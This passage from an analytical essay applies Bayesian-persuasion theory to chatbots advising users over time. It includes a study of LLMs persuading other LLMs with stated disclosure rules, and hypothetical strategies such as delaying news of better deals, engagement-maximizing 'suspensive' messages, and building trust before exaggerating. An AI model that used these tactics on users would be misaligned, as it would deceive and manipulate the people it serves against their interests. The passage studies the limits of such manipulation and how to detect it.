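Reputation seems a weak constraint on a chatbot with a long-term user, mainly because she gets little feedback. If a supplement doesn't help her sleep, she may blame stress. If the chatbot never mentioned a better option, she has nothing to review. Her chats are also private, whereas the customers in Best and Quigley's model share a public record. But unlike those customers, who each buy only once, she can reward or punish the chatbot herself over time. Best and Quigley cite earlier work showing that when both sides interact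 over the long run, truthful communication is enough to reach any payoffs that repeated interaction can sustain.

A sender's prospects also improve if receivers think from the start that it might simply follow a fixed rule. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) shows that for a class of persuasion problems, a patient sender can then build a reputation that secures the commitment payoff, as long as lying leaves it at least slightly worse off. People may find it easier to believe that a machine follows a fixed rule than that a salesman does.

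### A chatbot that announces its own rule

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried a more direct approach, in which a language model states its own disclosure rule in the conversation. For instance, a car seller tells the buyer that if the car is bad, she should assume an 80% chance that he is lying. He then describes the car and explains why buying it is still a good bet. The 80% figure is chosen to make her as likely as possible to buy.

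Language models played both persuader and listener. One version of the method spelled out the calculations, and another made the same case in everyday language. The researchers compared these with a simple attempt to persuade and with a stronger one that used emotional appeals and other rhetoric. In one setting the persuader received the relevant probabilities and payoffs, and in the other it had to work them out from the story. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 tried to persuade listeners that knew about Bayesian persuasion, in 1,000 scenarios, they accepted this often:

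| Method | Probabilities given | Probabilities inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule with calculations | 98% | 89% |
| Stated rule in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
| Rhetoric | 38% | 74% |
| Simple attempt | 21% | 62% |

It is less clear why the method works. In a separate test with 100 scenarios per condition, correct calculations persuaded 80% of these listeners and incorrect ones 56%, so the listeners did pay some attention to the mathematics. But calculations whose numbers referred to something irrelevant still persuaded 75%, and the five-point difference from correct calculations could easily be chance. In the everyday version, acceptance also depended only weakly on the stakes. Tripling the loss from a bad outcome reduced acceptance from 58% to 50%, compared with a drop from 96% to 31% in the version with calculations. A listener who was weighing the odds should have become much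 more cautious.

The human evidence is limited. Twenty-five AI researchers compared messages without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred the ones with a stated rule 63% of the time. They didn't have to decide whether to buy anything. Some said the calculations gave "a sense of authority", though they hadn't fully checked them.

He and colleagues present the method as a way to do without prior commitment. But nothing makes the persuader keep to the rule it states, and the success rate measures only how often the listener accepts. In the theory's terms, the announcement is itself cheap talk, so it can't replace commitment. If the prosecutor announces that he will report only 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty, he can still report all of them. A judge who believes him convicts all 1,000 defendants, 700 of them innocent, when U* allows only 600 convictions. A judge who realizes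 this acquits everyone.

An announcement tells the receiver which rule the sender claims to follow, which gives her or an auditor something to check. If a chatbot says that it recommends bad products 20% of the time and an audit finds 60%, its operator has a problem it wouldn't have had if the chatbot had said nothing. It is unclear whether such announcements would keep working without any checks. He et al. warn that widespread use could make users skeptical of them, but their experiments covered only short interactions.

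## What changes, and what does not, over many conversations

If the supplement user applies Bayes' theorem correctly and knows the chatbot's disclosure rule, including how it adapts to her, talking to the same chatbot every week doesn't move her average belief at all. This is true even though the chatbot has many chances to persuade her, while the prosecutor had only one report per defendant. The chatbot remembers which arguments worked on her, and it can drop an argument when she objects and come back to the subject when she seems more receptive.

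### Why the average stays put

Bayes plausibility applies to each message separately. Whatever she believes today, her possible beliefs after the next message average out to today's belief:

E[belief next week | everything so far] = belief today

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. If her belief next week will, on average, equal today's, and the same holds from each week to the next, then her belief after a year will also, on average, equal today's. If she could predict that the chatbot would leave her more convinced next week, she should already be more convinced now.

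This reasoning still holds when the chatbot adapts to her. She learns nothing new about the supplement from her own replies, and she knows how the chatbot responds to them. A year of chats is therefore equivalent to one long message sent under one complicated disclosure rule. If the chatbot keeps trying arguments in search of one that persuades her, she takes that into account too, and she isn't persuaded by an argument she would eventually have heard whether or not the supplement works.

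For example, suppose the chatbot discusses 900 claims with her, each of which she thinks is 30% likely, and 270 of them are true. In the first week it uses the prosecutor's rule, which takes her to either 50% or 0%. In the second week it drops the claims she has rejected and presents more evidence on the others, which takes her to either 90% or 0%:

| Path of her belief | Claims | Of which false |
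|---|---|---|
| 30% → 50% → 90% | 300 | 30 |
| 30% → 50% → 0% | 240 | 240 |
| 30% → 0% | 360 | 360 |

She ends up at 90% on a third of the claims and at 0% on the rest, an average of 30%.

This average reflects her own expectations, before she knows which claims are true. If a claim is false, her belief in it falls on average, as it does after a single disclosure. Each further informative conversation lowers her belief again on average, so persistence works against a chatbot pushing a falsehood.

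### The chance of ever becoming convinced

A sender may only need her to be very confident once, when she signs a contract, regardless of what she believes on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance of this. If her prior is p, the probability that her belief *ever* reaches q is at most p/q, however many conversations she has.

To see why, suppose we record her belief about each claim when it first reaches q, or her final belief if it never does. The recorded beliefs still average p, because choosing when to stop cannot make a fair game profitable. The share of claims that reach q is therefore at most p/q, by the same arithmetic that limited the prosecutor to 60%. If her prior is 30%, she reaches 90% confidence on at most a third of the claims.

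The limit for false claims is again much tighter. Only a tenth of the claims that reach 90% are false, which is at most 1/30 of all claims. Dividing by the 70% of claims that are false gives 1/21, or just under 5%. In general:

P(ever reaching q | claim false) ≤ [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

The chance of bringing her to a given level of confidence in a false claim is at most her prior odds divided by the odds at that level. If she starts at 50% and the sender wants her 99% sure of a falsehood, the chance of success is at most 1/99. The two-week plan in the table exactly reaches both limits for a prior of 30%: 300 of the 900 claims get to 90%, including 30 of the 630 false ones.

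The earlier limits for a single disclosure therefore hold for a whole relationship. A chatbot can't exceed them by waiting to suggest a purchase until the person is most convinced.

The bound protects her less than it might seem to, for two reasons:

- It applies to one claim at a time. If she discusses 500 false claims over the years and starts at 50% on each, about five could reach 99%.
- It averages over the evidence that might have turned up. If a single freak trial result misleads one user, it may mislead everyone who hears about it.

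### How much a rational belief can move

A Bayesian's belief also can't swing back and forth indefinitely. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure movement by adding up the squared changes in belief. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the current belief. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%.

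Suppose her belief goes from π to π′. A little algebra gives

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The left side is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. On the right, 2π − 1 is known before the message arrives, and π − π′ averages zero because her belief is a martingale. The right side therefore averages zero, so expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This holds for each step, so it holds for the sum over any number of steps.

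Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so her expected total movement is at most p(1 − p). For a prior of 30%, this limit is 0.21, and she reaches it only if she eventually learns the truth. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so she should expect no more than about five such swings, even over years of conversation. In the two-week plan, movement averages 0.18. The remaining 0.03 is the uncertainty she still has about the claims that end at 90%.

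Augenblick and Rabin give an example with two coin tosses. Before the tosses, an observer puts the chance of two heads at 25%. If the first coin lands heads and the second tails, her belief goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, which is a movement of 5/16. Two heads also give 5/16, while the two sequences that start with tails give 1/16 each. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

### Checking real records of belief

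This identity lets researchers test a person's rationality using only a record of her stated probabilities over time, without knowing what she read or heard. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) makes the same point, that the "correct" amount of movement doesn't depend on the process that produced the evidence. Such a test would be useful for private chats, since users could report their beliefs without sharing the conversations.

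One person's record on one question can be enough to reject rationality, but only if her belief moves a great deal. From a prior of 50%, a rational person's expected movement is at most 0.25, so her total movement exceeds 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin tighten this cutoff to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is near 1.31, equivalent to about 33 swings of 20 points.

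Too little movement on one question doesn't prove that a person is irrational. In another of their examples, a politician wins an election unless he makes a gaffe, and each quiet day makes his victory slightly more likely. An observer who starts at 50% may climb to 100% in tiny steps, with almost no total movement. A user whose belief creeps upward over months of chats may also be rational. But if the user is rational, sudden falls must balance the slow climbs across many such questions.

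With records from many people or questions, researchers can compare average movement with the average reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin did this for more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% too much, and those whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, average price movement almost exactly matched the average reduction in uncertainty once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

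*How Much Can I Make* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found a far larger gap in a representative survey of wage expectations, where average movement was 518% of the average reduction in uncertainty.

Careless answers can cause some of this excess, because random errors add movement without adding information. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, however, modest errors had little effect. When reports of a true belief of 50% were spread over a range about 20 points wide, measured movement was only 8% too high. Brown and Chan ran their own simulations and concluded that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain their result.

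The test can miss persuasion. It measures excess movement as a tendency for beliefs to drift back toward 50%, which happens when people overreact to news or forget what they already knew. A change that starts at exactly 50% always passes, because 2π − 1 is then zero. If a chatbot moved every user from 50% to 75% on a false claim, the test would not detect it.

Researchers could check more directly whether beliefs move toward the chatbot's side on average. They could take many questions with known answers, randomly assign the chatbot a side on each, and ask users for probabilities before and after talking with it. If users started with well-calibrated probabilities and updated rationally, the average shift toward the assigned side would be zero.

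Researchers also use the martingale property to test language models. *Martingale Score* (2025) checks whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will change. A model that becomes more confident in whatever it already believed is entrenching its beliefs instead of responding to evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this check and the movement test to AI agents. Updates that look rational don't guarantee an unbiased average. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that beliefs can drift when the receiver's trust in a source doesn't match how the source behaves.

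### What the sender gains is control over timing

Suppose the user decides each month whether to buy the supplement, and the facts about it never change. In any given month, the probability that her belief is at 50% or higher is at most 60%. If she acts on her current belief, the chatbot's average monthly payoff can't exceed the commitment value U*, which is 0.6. The chatbot reaches this value by disclosing once at the start and then saying nothing more about the supplement. Disclosing later would only lose early sales.

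The economics of gradually using up private information goes back to Aumann and Maschler's work on arms control. In their model, as Kamenica describes it, two players forever repeat a game in which one's gain is the other's loss. Only one player knows which of two possible games they are playing, but the other can watch his actions.

In a standard illustration, the informed player chooses Top or Bottom each day and his rival chooses Left or Right. In game A the informed player wins $1 if the choices are Top and Left, and in game B he wins $1 if they are Bottom and Right. The two games are equally likely, and only he knows which one they are playing. If he uses what he knows, he always plays Top in game A and Bottom in game B. His rival works out the game from the first day's play, and the informed player never wins again. If he ignores what he knows and picks at random, he wins about one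 day in four for as long as they play. Acting on information reveals it, so a player can sometimes win more over many days by ignoring what he knows.

When the facts change over time, a sender can keep gaining new private information. *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2014) studies an adviser who earns a fee each time an investor makes a risky investment. Market conditions change at random but tend to persist, so what the adviser reveals today also tells the investor something about tomorrow. The investor knows the adviser's rule for disclosing information and acts on her current belief.

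The adviser should say nothing while the investor is already willing to invest, because information can't raise today's fee and he can always reveal it later. When she isn't willing, he has to weigh a chance of a fee now against a better chance later, which Hörner and Skrzypacz illustrate with two rounds of investment. Suppose that conditions are either good or bad, that they stay the same from one month to the next 90% of the time, and that the investor needs to be at least 40% sure they are good. She starts at 30%. If the adviser discloses as the prosecutor would, she invests with a probability of 75% in the first month and 81% in the second. If he stays silent in the first month, she doesn't invest then, but he can raise the probability for the second month to 85%. Disclosing early therefore lowers his chance of a fee in the second month by about four percentage points, but the 75% chance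 of a fee in the first month more than makes up for it.

Under the simple policy, which Renault and colleagues call "greedy", the adviser maximizes the chance of investment today and reveals no more than that requires. They prove that this policy is optimal whenever there are only two possible states, no matter how patient the adviser is or how quickly conditions change. With more states it is often optimal, but they give a counterexample.

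### The delayed beep

Ely (2017), in *Beeps*, has the clearest example of what timing can achieve. An office worker stops to check her email once she thinks a message is probably waiting. Her computer can beep when a message arrives, and whoever designs the beep wants her to keep working for as long as possible. Suppose that messages arrive at random, on average once an hour, and that she checks when the probability of a waiting message rises above 50%. Ely's formulas then give these results:

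| Policy | Average time before she stops working |
|---|---|
| Never beep | 42 minutes |
| Beep at once for every message | 60 minutes |
| Beep at once for 80% of messages, chosen at random | 70 minutes |
| Beep 42 minutes after the first message arrives | 102 minutes |

Without a beep, her suspicion grows to 50% after 42 minutes. With an immediate beep, silence reassures her that the inbox is empty, but the beep interrupts her as soon as a message arrives.

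The delayed beep avoids both problems. It can't sound during the first 42 minutes, so her belief rises to 50% as before. From then on, if she hears no beep, she knows that no message arrived more than 42 minutes ago, and there is a 50% chance that one has arrived since. Her belief therefore stays at 50%, just low enough for her to carry on, until the beep sounds. Ely shows that this policy is optimal.

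Nobody has deceived her, because she knows about the delay and is right that a message is waiting half the time. This is consistent with the martingale property, which applies to a fixed claim such as "a message arrived before ten o'clock", whereas "a message is waiting now" is a different claim every minute. If a user relies on a chatbot to tell her when a better insurance policy comes on the market, the chatbot could similarly keep her with her current insurer by reporting better deals late, even if she knew about the delay.

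The general solution uses the same string pulled over a graph as a single disclosure does, except that the graph now includes the future. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, summarize Ely's result as

V = cav[(1 − δ)u + δ(V ∘ f)]

Here u is the sender's payoff today at each possible belief, f gives the belief the receiver will drift to by tomorrow if she hears nothing, and δ is the weight on the future. V is the value of the whole relationship to the sender, and "cav" means taking the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above a function. V depends only on the receiver's current belief, so in this model a chatbot with a complete chat history has no advantage over one that knows only what she believes now.

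### Paying with future information

So far the receiver has acted on her current belief without looking ahead. If she expects useful information later, the sender can use that information as a reward. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) shows that a sender who wants to control when the receiver acts must promise enough future information to make waiting worthwhile.

Such promises can let a sender exceed the single-disclosure limit. Suppose the chatbot's operator sells a supplement that is identical to a generic one but costs $1 more. No evidence about whether the supplement works would make a rational user buy the expensive version, so U* is zero. But if the chatbot gives good health advice only to people who bought the expensive version last month, and the advice is worth more than $1 a month to the user, she will buy it, in effect paying the operator for advice. For this to work, the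 chatbot has to see what she buys, and she has to believe it will do what it promised.

A sender may also just want her to keep coming back. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) models a platform that tries to hold a user's attention for as long as possible while she gathers information for a decision. The platform's best policy uses "decisive" messages, which give her enough information to decide at once, and "suspensive" messages, which leave her more uncertain than she was at the start.

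Someone torn evenly between two apartments might ask a chatbot about them every day. If it has a 2% chance each day of settling the matter and otherwise tells her nothing useful, she will keep asking for 50 days on average, as long as the eventual answer is worth the time. Her belief stays at 50% until the day it jumps, so no belief test would detect anything unusual. *Engagement Maximization* finds that the policy that holds her attention longest also leaves her worst off.

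## When the AI system learns about the person and the person learns from experience

In the analysis so far, the chatbot knows how sure the user needs to be before she buys, and she knows how it chooses its messages. In practice, the chatbot has to learn this about her from what she does after each message, and she has to learn how it chooses messages from how its advice turns out.

Computer scientists measure such learning by regret, which is how much worse a learner did over many rounds than it would have done with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a commuter alternates between two routes and spends 50 hours on the road, when the faster route alone would have taken 40, his regret is 10 hours. For a sender, the fixed choice is a disclosure rule. If the receiver never changes, the best rule earns the commitment value U* in each round, so over T rounds

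regret = T × U* − the sender's total payoff

Total regret can keep growing while the average regret per round shrinks. If total regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, the average has dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. A learner whose average regret shrinks toward zero is called a no-regret learner.

### Finding the judge's threshold

Suppose the prosecutor no longer knows how sure the judge must be before she convicts. He knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that she acquits if she hears nothing, so her threshold must lie between 30% and 100%, an interval of length 0.7. The actual threshold is 50%, and he faces her in one case after another.

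He can find it by bisection, which means testing the midpoint of the interval and discarding half of it each time. His first investigation flags every guilty defendant and 23% of the innocent ones, so a "guilty" report raises her belief to 65%. If she convicts, he knows that her threshold is 65% or lower. Seven such reports give him this:

| Her belief after the "guilty" report | Verdict | Where her threshold must lie |
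|---|---|---|
| 65.0% | Convict | 30.0% to 65.0% |
| 47.5% | Acquit | 47.5% to 65.0% |
| 56.3% | Convict | 47.5% to 56.3% |
| 51.9% | Convict | 47.5% to 51.9% |
| 49.7% | Acquit | 49.7% to 51.9% |
| 50.8% | Convict | 49.7% to 50.8% |
| 50.2% | Convict | 49.7% to 50.2% |

The interval is now about 0.005 wide. He learns nothing from "innocent" reports, because she acquits after them whatever her threshold is, so he needs about 12 cases to get seven informative ones. From then on he aims for a belief of 50.2% and wins 59.7% of his cases. Over 1,000 defendants, he gets about 595 convictions, compared with 600 if he had known her threshold from the start.

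Learning about the judge brings him up to the limit, U*, but never above it, because she still knows his rule in every case.

The chance to learn is still worth a lot to him. In *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) show that a sender with only one attempt can always come within 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, of what he would get if he knew the threshold. He does this by randomizing how many innocent defendants he mixes in with the guilty. Against this judge, however, this cautious rule wins only 23% of cases, fewer than the 30% he would win by revealing everything, though it does better against more lenient judges. The guarantee also requires him to know which facts make her more willing to convict. If a sender doesn't know that, and many different facts are possible, Babichenko and colleagues show that no rule guarantees a useful result.

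Bisection is also fragile, because if the judge misreads a single report, the prosecutor may discard the half of the interval that contains her threshold. Once he has found the threshold, a safety margin like Chen and Lin's protects him against small lapses, though aiming for a belief of 55%, for example, would lower his conviction rate from 60% to about 55%.

### How quickly a sender can learn in general

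The prosecutor had an easy problem, with two possible facts, two possible verdicts and a judge who never changed. *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder one, in which the sender may face a different type of receiver each time. The sender knows the possible types and what each wants, but an adversary picks the order in which they appear.

Suppose the judge needs to be 50% sure on lenient days and 75% sure on strict days, and the two kinds of day are equally common but come in no predictable order. The prosecutor's best fixed rule aims to make the judge 75% sure every day, and it wins 40% of cases. If he had known each morning what kind of day it was, he would have won 50%. A sender with low regret in this model wins close to 40% of cases, so a person whose standards shift unpredictably is harder to exploit, even for a sender that learns well.

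If the sender learns the receiver's type after each round, its average regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If it sees only her action, its average regret shrinks much more slowly under the method of Castiglioni and colleagues. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that achieves the 1/√T rate in this case too.

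Computation is another obstacle. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that finding even a roughly optimal disclosure rule is NP-hard, so almost certainly no method can both guarantee low regret and run in reasonable time each round. Bernasconi and colleagues avoid this problem by having the sender offer a menu of rules, from which the receiver picks the one she prefers. A chatbot does something similar when it asks a user whether she wants a quick recommendation or a full comparison, and it also learns from her answer what kind of user she is.

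Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, study a sender that knows what the receiver wants but doesn't know the prior, meaning how likely each possible fact is. For example, a platform might recommend videos from a new channel before it knows how good the channel usually is. Their algorithm keeps a set of priors that fit the cases seen so far, and makes recommendations that a user would be right to follow under every prior in the set.

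This would mean the prosecutor assumes the lowest plausible rate of guilt. If 30 of his first 100 defendants were guilty, the true rate could easily be as low as 21%. To be safe, he should flag only 27% of innocent defendants instead of 43%, and he then wins 49% of cases. After 10,000 defendants, the lowest plausible rate is about 29%, and he wins 59%. With a hundred times as many cases, his shortfall is roughly a tenth as large, as the 1/√T rate predicts. Zu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

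In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024), the sender knows neither the prior nor what the receiver wants, and sees only the receiver's actions. It tests one message at a time to learn which messages lead to which actions, then uses the best rule it can compute. This is bisection in more dimensions. The boundary between acquitting and convicting is a single point when there are two possible facts, but with more facts the boundaries become planes in a space of many dimensions. The sender has to locate these planes exactly, because a small error can cause it to miss one of the receiver's possible actions altogether.

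Its average regret also shrinks like 1/√T, but it starts from a far higher level. One factor in the bound is the number of ways to choose *d* things out of *d* + *n*, where *d* is the number of possible states and *n* the number of actions. This number is 6 with two states and two actions, and 184,756 with ten of each. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable. In their hardest examples, the best rule has to bring the receiver to one particular belief, and the number of candidates the sender must search grows exponentially with the number of states.

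### When the user has other sources

Most people don't rely on a chatbot alone. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) models a receiver who also consults a source the sender can't see, such as a review site. The sender knows the prior and what the receiver wants, but not how reliable her source is or what information it gives her.

Suppose the judge also hears from a witness who is right 80% of the time. When the witness points to guilt, she convicts if the prosecutor's report alone would put her belief in guilt at 20% or higher; when the witness points to innocence, the threshold is 80%. The prosecutor never hears the witness, but if he tries reports of different strengths, he will see the conviction rate jump at 20% and again at 80%. At the first jump, the rate rises from zero to 80% for guilty defendants and to 20% for innocent ones, so he can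 work out how reliable the witness is.

Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm searches for such jumps along a single line between beliefs, using repeated bisection. It needs to find at most one jump for each possible signal from the private source, so the number of exploration rounds grows only polynomially, even though the number of regions it would otherwise have to explore can grow exponentially with the number of states. Computing the final rule can still take exponential time. The result assumes that the receiver has just two options, that she is never indifferent between them once she knows the facts, and that her private source stays the same throughout.

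Even if the prosecutor learns everything about the witness, his best rule wins 43% of cases instead of 60%. That rule moves the judge's belief to either 20% or 80% before she takes the witness into account. If a receiver uses Bayes' theorem and knows the sender's rule, an outside source can never raise the sender's best payoff above U*, because a sender in full control could have imitated that source.

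### Rounds needed and rounds available

Leaving out logarithmic factors, these are the rates at which average regret shrinks:

| What the sender has to learn | Average regret shrinks like | Extra rounds needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Which known type it faces, seeing the type afterwards | 1/√T | 100 times as many |
| Which known type it faces, seeing only actions (2020 method) | 1/T^(1/5) | 100,000 times as many |
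| Which known type it faces, seeing only actions (2023 method) | 1/√T | 100 times as many |
| How common each state is | 1/√T | 100 times as many |
| How common each state is and what the receiver wants | 1/√T | 100 times as many |
| What the receiver's private source is like | 1/T^(1/4) | 10,000 times as many |

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed the number of rounds, T, so a bound of C√T guarantees nothing until T is larger than C². With ten states and ten actions, the factor of 184,756 in C alone means that this takes about 34 billion rounds. A person who exchanges ten messages a day with a chatbot exchanges 3,650 in a year.

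But these bounds cover the worst case and can be very loose. For the prosecutor's problem, the formula of Bacchiocchi and colleagues gives no guarantee for at least the first 18,000 rounds, while bisection took him 12 rounds. He was quick because he already knew the rate of guilt and what the judge cared about, and had only one number left to find.

An AI system that has talked with millions of people could start from a similar position with a new user, though this doesn't establish that language models actually make such inferences. If the system knew that everyone has one of eight possible thresholds, three informative replies would be enough to identify the new user's threshold. The bigger difficulty may be that the same decision has to come up repeatedly. Knowing how sure someone needs to be before trying a free app is little help in predicting how sure she needs to be before changing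 insurers, and she may change insurers only once in ten years.

### A judge who knows that she is being studied

All these results assume that the receiver does whatever is best for her in the current round. Zu and colleagues justify this by treating her as a stream of different users, each making a single choice. But someone who talks to the same chatbot for years has a reason to consider future rounds too.

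Suppose the judge realizes that the prosecutor is searching for her threshold, and acts as if she had to be 90% sure of guilt to convict. She acquits after five of his seven informative reports, although each of those defendants was probably guilty. This loses her about three correct verdicts. The prosecutor concludes that her threshold is 90% and designs his investigations accordingly. He now wins a third of his cases, and she gives the right verdict for 967 defendants out of 1,000 instead of 700. Her gains make up for the early losses within about a dozen cases.

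The judge has to keep bluffing, and the bluff works only because the prosecutor didn't know her threshold at the start. If he suspected it, he would infer less from her acquittals, and the regret guarantees would no longer apply to him. A far-sighted receiver therefore has some influence over what a sender discloses when the sender can learn from her behavior, which she didn't have when it knew her threshold from the start.

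### A user who learns from results

A chatbot's user, unlike the judge, may not know the chatbot's rule, or even how common good products are. But she can keep track of what happened after each kind of message. Chen and Lin considered such a receiver in 2023, and in their 2024 follow-up, the source of the notation U*, they worked out how much a sender can gain from her.

In each round, the person decides how she will respond to each possible message. The sender then chooses a disclosure rule, sees the facts and sends a message. It can change its rule every round, and it may know her learning method and even her plan for the current round. Promising to follow a rule would make no difference, because she learns only from results.

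Her regret compares what she earned with what she would have earned by always giving the same response to the same message. Swap regret is a stricter test. It asks how much she would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, for each action separately. If v is her payoff in a round, s the message and a the action she took, the two are:

- regret: the largest possible total of v(d(s)) − v(a), where d picks one action for each message;
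- swap regret: the largest possible total of v(d(s, a)) − v(a), where d picks a replacement for each combination of message and action.

The follow-up paper proves four things:

- If her regret is low, the sender can get close to U* by using one fixed rule throughout. The shortfall is at most proportional to the square root of her average regret.
- No cleverer strategy removes this shortfall in general. For any strategy the sender adopts, some low-regret receiver holds it to roughly the same level.
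- If her swap regret is low, the sender can't exceed U* by more than an amount proportional to her average swap regret, however it adapts to her.
- If her learning is "mean-based", the sender can sometimes get far more than U*. A mean-based learner nearly always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far after the same message. Many standard learning algorithms work this way, and they can have low regret without having low swap regret.

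These results require some conditions, mainly that each of her options is strictly best under some belief. Chen and Lin give an example where this condition fails. The sender benefits when she chooses an option that is never better for her than the alternative and only sometimes as good. A sender that could get her to choose that option half the time if she broke ties in its favor may never get her to choose it, because she loses nothing by always choosing the alternative.

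The first result is that a prosecutor can win close to 60% of cases without any commitment if the judge merely learns from results, because she never asks why he would keep to his rule. Against a rational judge, a prosecutor who relied on his reputation won only 30%.

To prove the cap, we treat each message and the action she took as a single combined message and average over all rounds. The result is a possible disclosure rule for a single round, even if the sender changed its behavior between rounds. Low swap regret means that her actions were nearly best responses to this averaged rule, so the sender can't do much better than U*.

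### Building trust and then using it up

A chatbot's obvious way to exploit a learner is to be honest until she trusts it and then stop being honest. Suppose that 30% of products are good. Buying a good product is worth +1 to her, and buying a bad one is worth −1. She buys a recommended product as long as the values of her past purchases total more than zero.

For the first N rounds, the chatbot recommends only good products. She makes 0.3N purchases and is ahead by 0.3N. Then it recommends everything. Each purchase now loses her 0.4 on average (0.3 − 0.7), so her lead lasts for another 0.3N ÷ 0.4 = 0.75N rounds, and she buys in all of them. She has then bought 1.05N products in 1.75N rounds, which is exactly 60%, or U*. Half of the products she bought were good, the same proportion as in the prosecutor's "guilty" reports, but the chatbot reaches it by being honest first and exaggerating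 later.

No other order would have done better. Each bad purchase cancels out one good one, so if she does no worse than someone who never buys, at most half her purchases can be bad. Since only 30% of products are good, she buys at most 60% of the time. If she falls behind by an average of 0.01 per round, the limit rises only to 61%.

A buyer's imperfect learning may hurt the sender much more than it helps. Suppose the buyer loses an average of 0.01 per round compared with the best response to the sender's messages, because she sometimes refuses products worth buying. The sender should then leave a safety margin, so that 57% of the products it recommends are good. Even so, in the worst case its sales fall from 60% to about 45%.

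More generally, this kind of exploitation can't succeed when she has only two options and her regret is low for each message. If she replaced every purchase with a refusal, or every refusal with a purchase, she would be making the same choice every time. Her swap regret is therefore at most twice her regret, and the cap at U* applies.

### How a third option lets the sender win

With three options, the two kinds of regret come apart. The follow-up paper proves this with an example that one can read as a story about an investor and her adviser. Each week, the market is equally likely to rise or fall, and only the adviser knows which. The payoffs are artificial:

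| Investor's action | Market falls | Market rises |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | Investor +0.1, adviser 0 | Investor −1, adviser 0 |
| Buy | Investor −1, adviser 0 | Investor +1, adviser 0 |
| Wait | Investor 0, adviser −2 | Investor 0, adviser +2 |

(The paper's table gives the adviser −2 when she buys in a falling market, but its proof uses 0. With −2, the strategy below would earn him nothing.)

The adviser wants the investor to wait when the market is about to rise. A rational investor who knows his rule waits only if she thinks a rise is no more likely than a fall. Her waiting then earns him nothing on average, so U* is zero.

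Now suppose she is a mean-based learner, and he advises her for 400 weeks by showing her a red or green light. For the first 200 weeks, red means the market will fall and green means it will rise. She learns to sell on red and buy on green, and he earns nothing. By week 200, selling on red has earned her 10 and buying on green has earned her 100.

In week 201, he switches the colors. Red now comes before a rise, so selling loses her 1 each time, and after about ten red lights her earnings from selling are gone. She doesn't start buying on red, because buying would have lost her 100 in the first half and has not yet made up for it. So she waits through about 90 rising markets, and he earns 2 each time. On green she keeps buying in falling markets, because her earlier gains of 100 don't run out until the end.

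He finishes with about 180, or 0.45 per week, when U* is zero. She finishes with nothing, although she would have earned 220 by following honest signals throughout.

Her regret is zero. After red lights, always buying or always waiting would also have earned her nothing, and always selling would have lost her 90. The same is true of green lights. But her swap regret is 90, because the market rose every time she waited after a red light, and buying instead would have earned her 90. A learner who checked for this pattern would have started buying, which would have ended the adviser's profits.

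### Which kind of learner a person resembles

These papers prove theorems about algorithms, and none tested people. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it has mostly been right over the years is reasoning somewhat like the mean-based investor. It is less common to ask, for each choice separately, whether another choice would have been better on the occasions when that one was made.

But the adviser's plan also works only if she gives week 1 as much weight as week 399, and few people would go on buying through 100 losses in a row. Suppose she remembers only the last 20 lights of each color. After the switch, she still waits on red for a while, which earns the adviser money. But she soon spends an equally long period waiting on green, which costs him just as much, and then she has learned the new meanings. Overall, this trick earns him nothing against her. A different trick might work, though,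 because there is no general guarantee for someone with a short memory.

Low regret also takes time to achieve. For two options and two messages, a standard algorithm's regret after T rounds is of the order of 2√T. If we treat that figure as exact, the buyer's average regret could still be about 0.1 per round after a year of daily recommendations, so the limit on her purchases would be about 70% instead of 60%. Bringing it down to 61% would take more than a century. A person with good judgment may learn much faster than this worst case suggests, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

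All of this assumes that she finds out how her choices turned out, as the investor does every week. Chatbot users get much less feedback, and someone who asks whom to vote for gets hardly any. Without feedback, she can't keep either kind of regret low, and the cap at U* doesn't protect her.

The cap also excludes almost every real user, because it covers only receivers without private information. A user knows things about her health, her budget and her other sources that the chatbot doesn't. According to the follow-up paper, the cap does not hold in general for receivers with private information, even if their swap regret is low. For the judge who knew the prosecutor's rule, such information was purely a protection, and the witness cut the prosecutor's best conviction rate from 60% to 43%. These theorems give no comparable limit for someone with private information who learns only from results,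 and the paper leaves open how much a sender could gain from her.

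## When the person misjudges how messages are chosen

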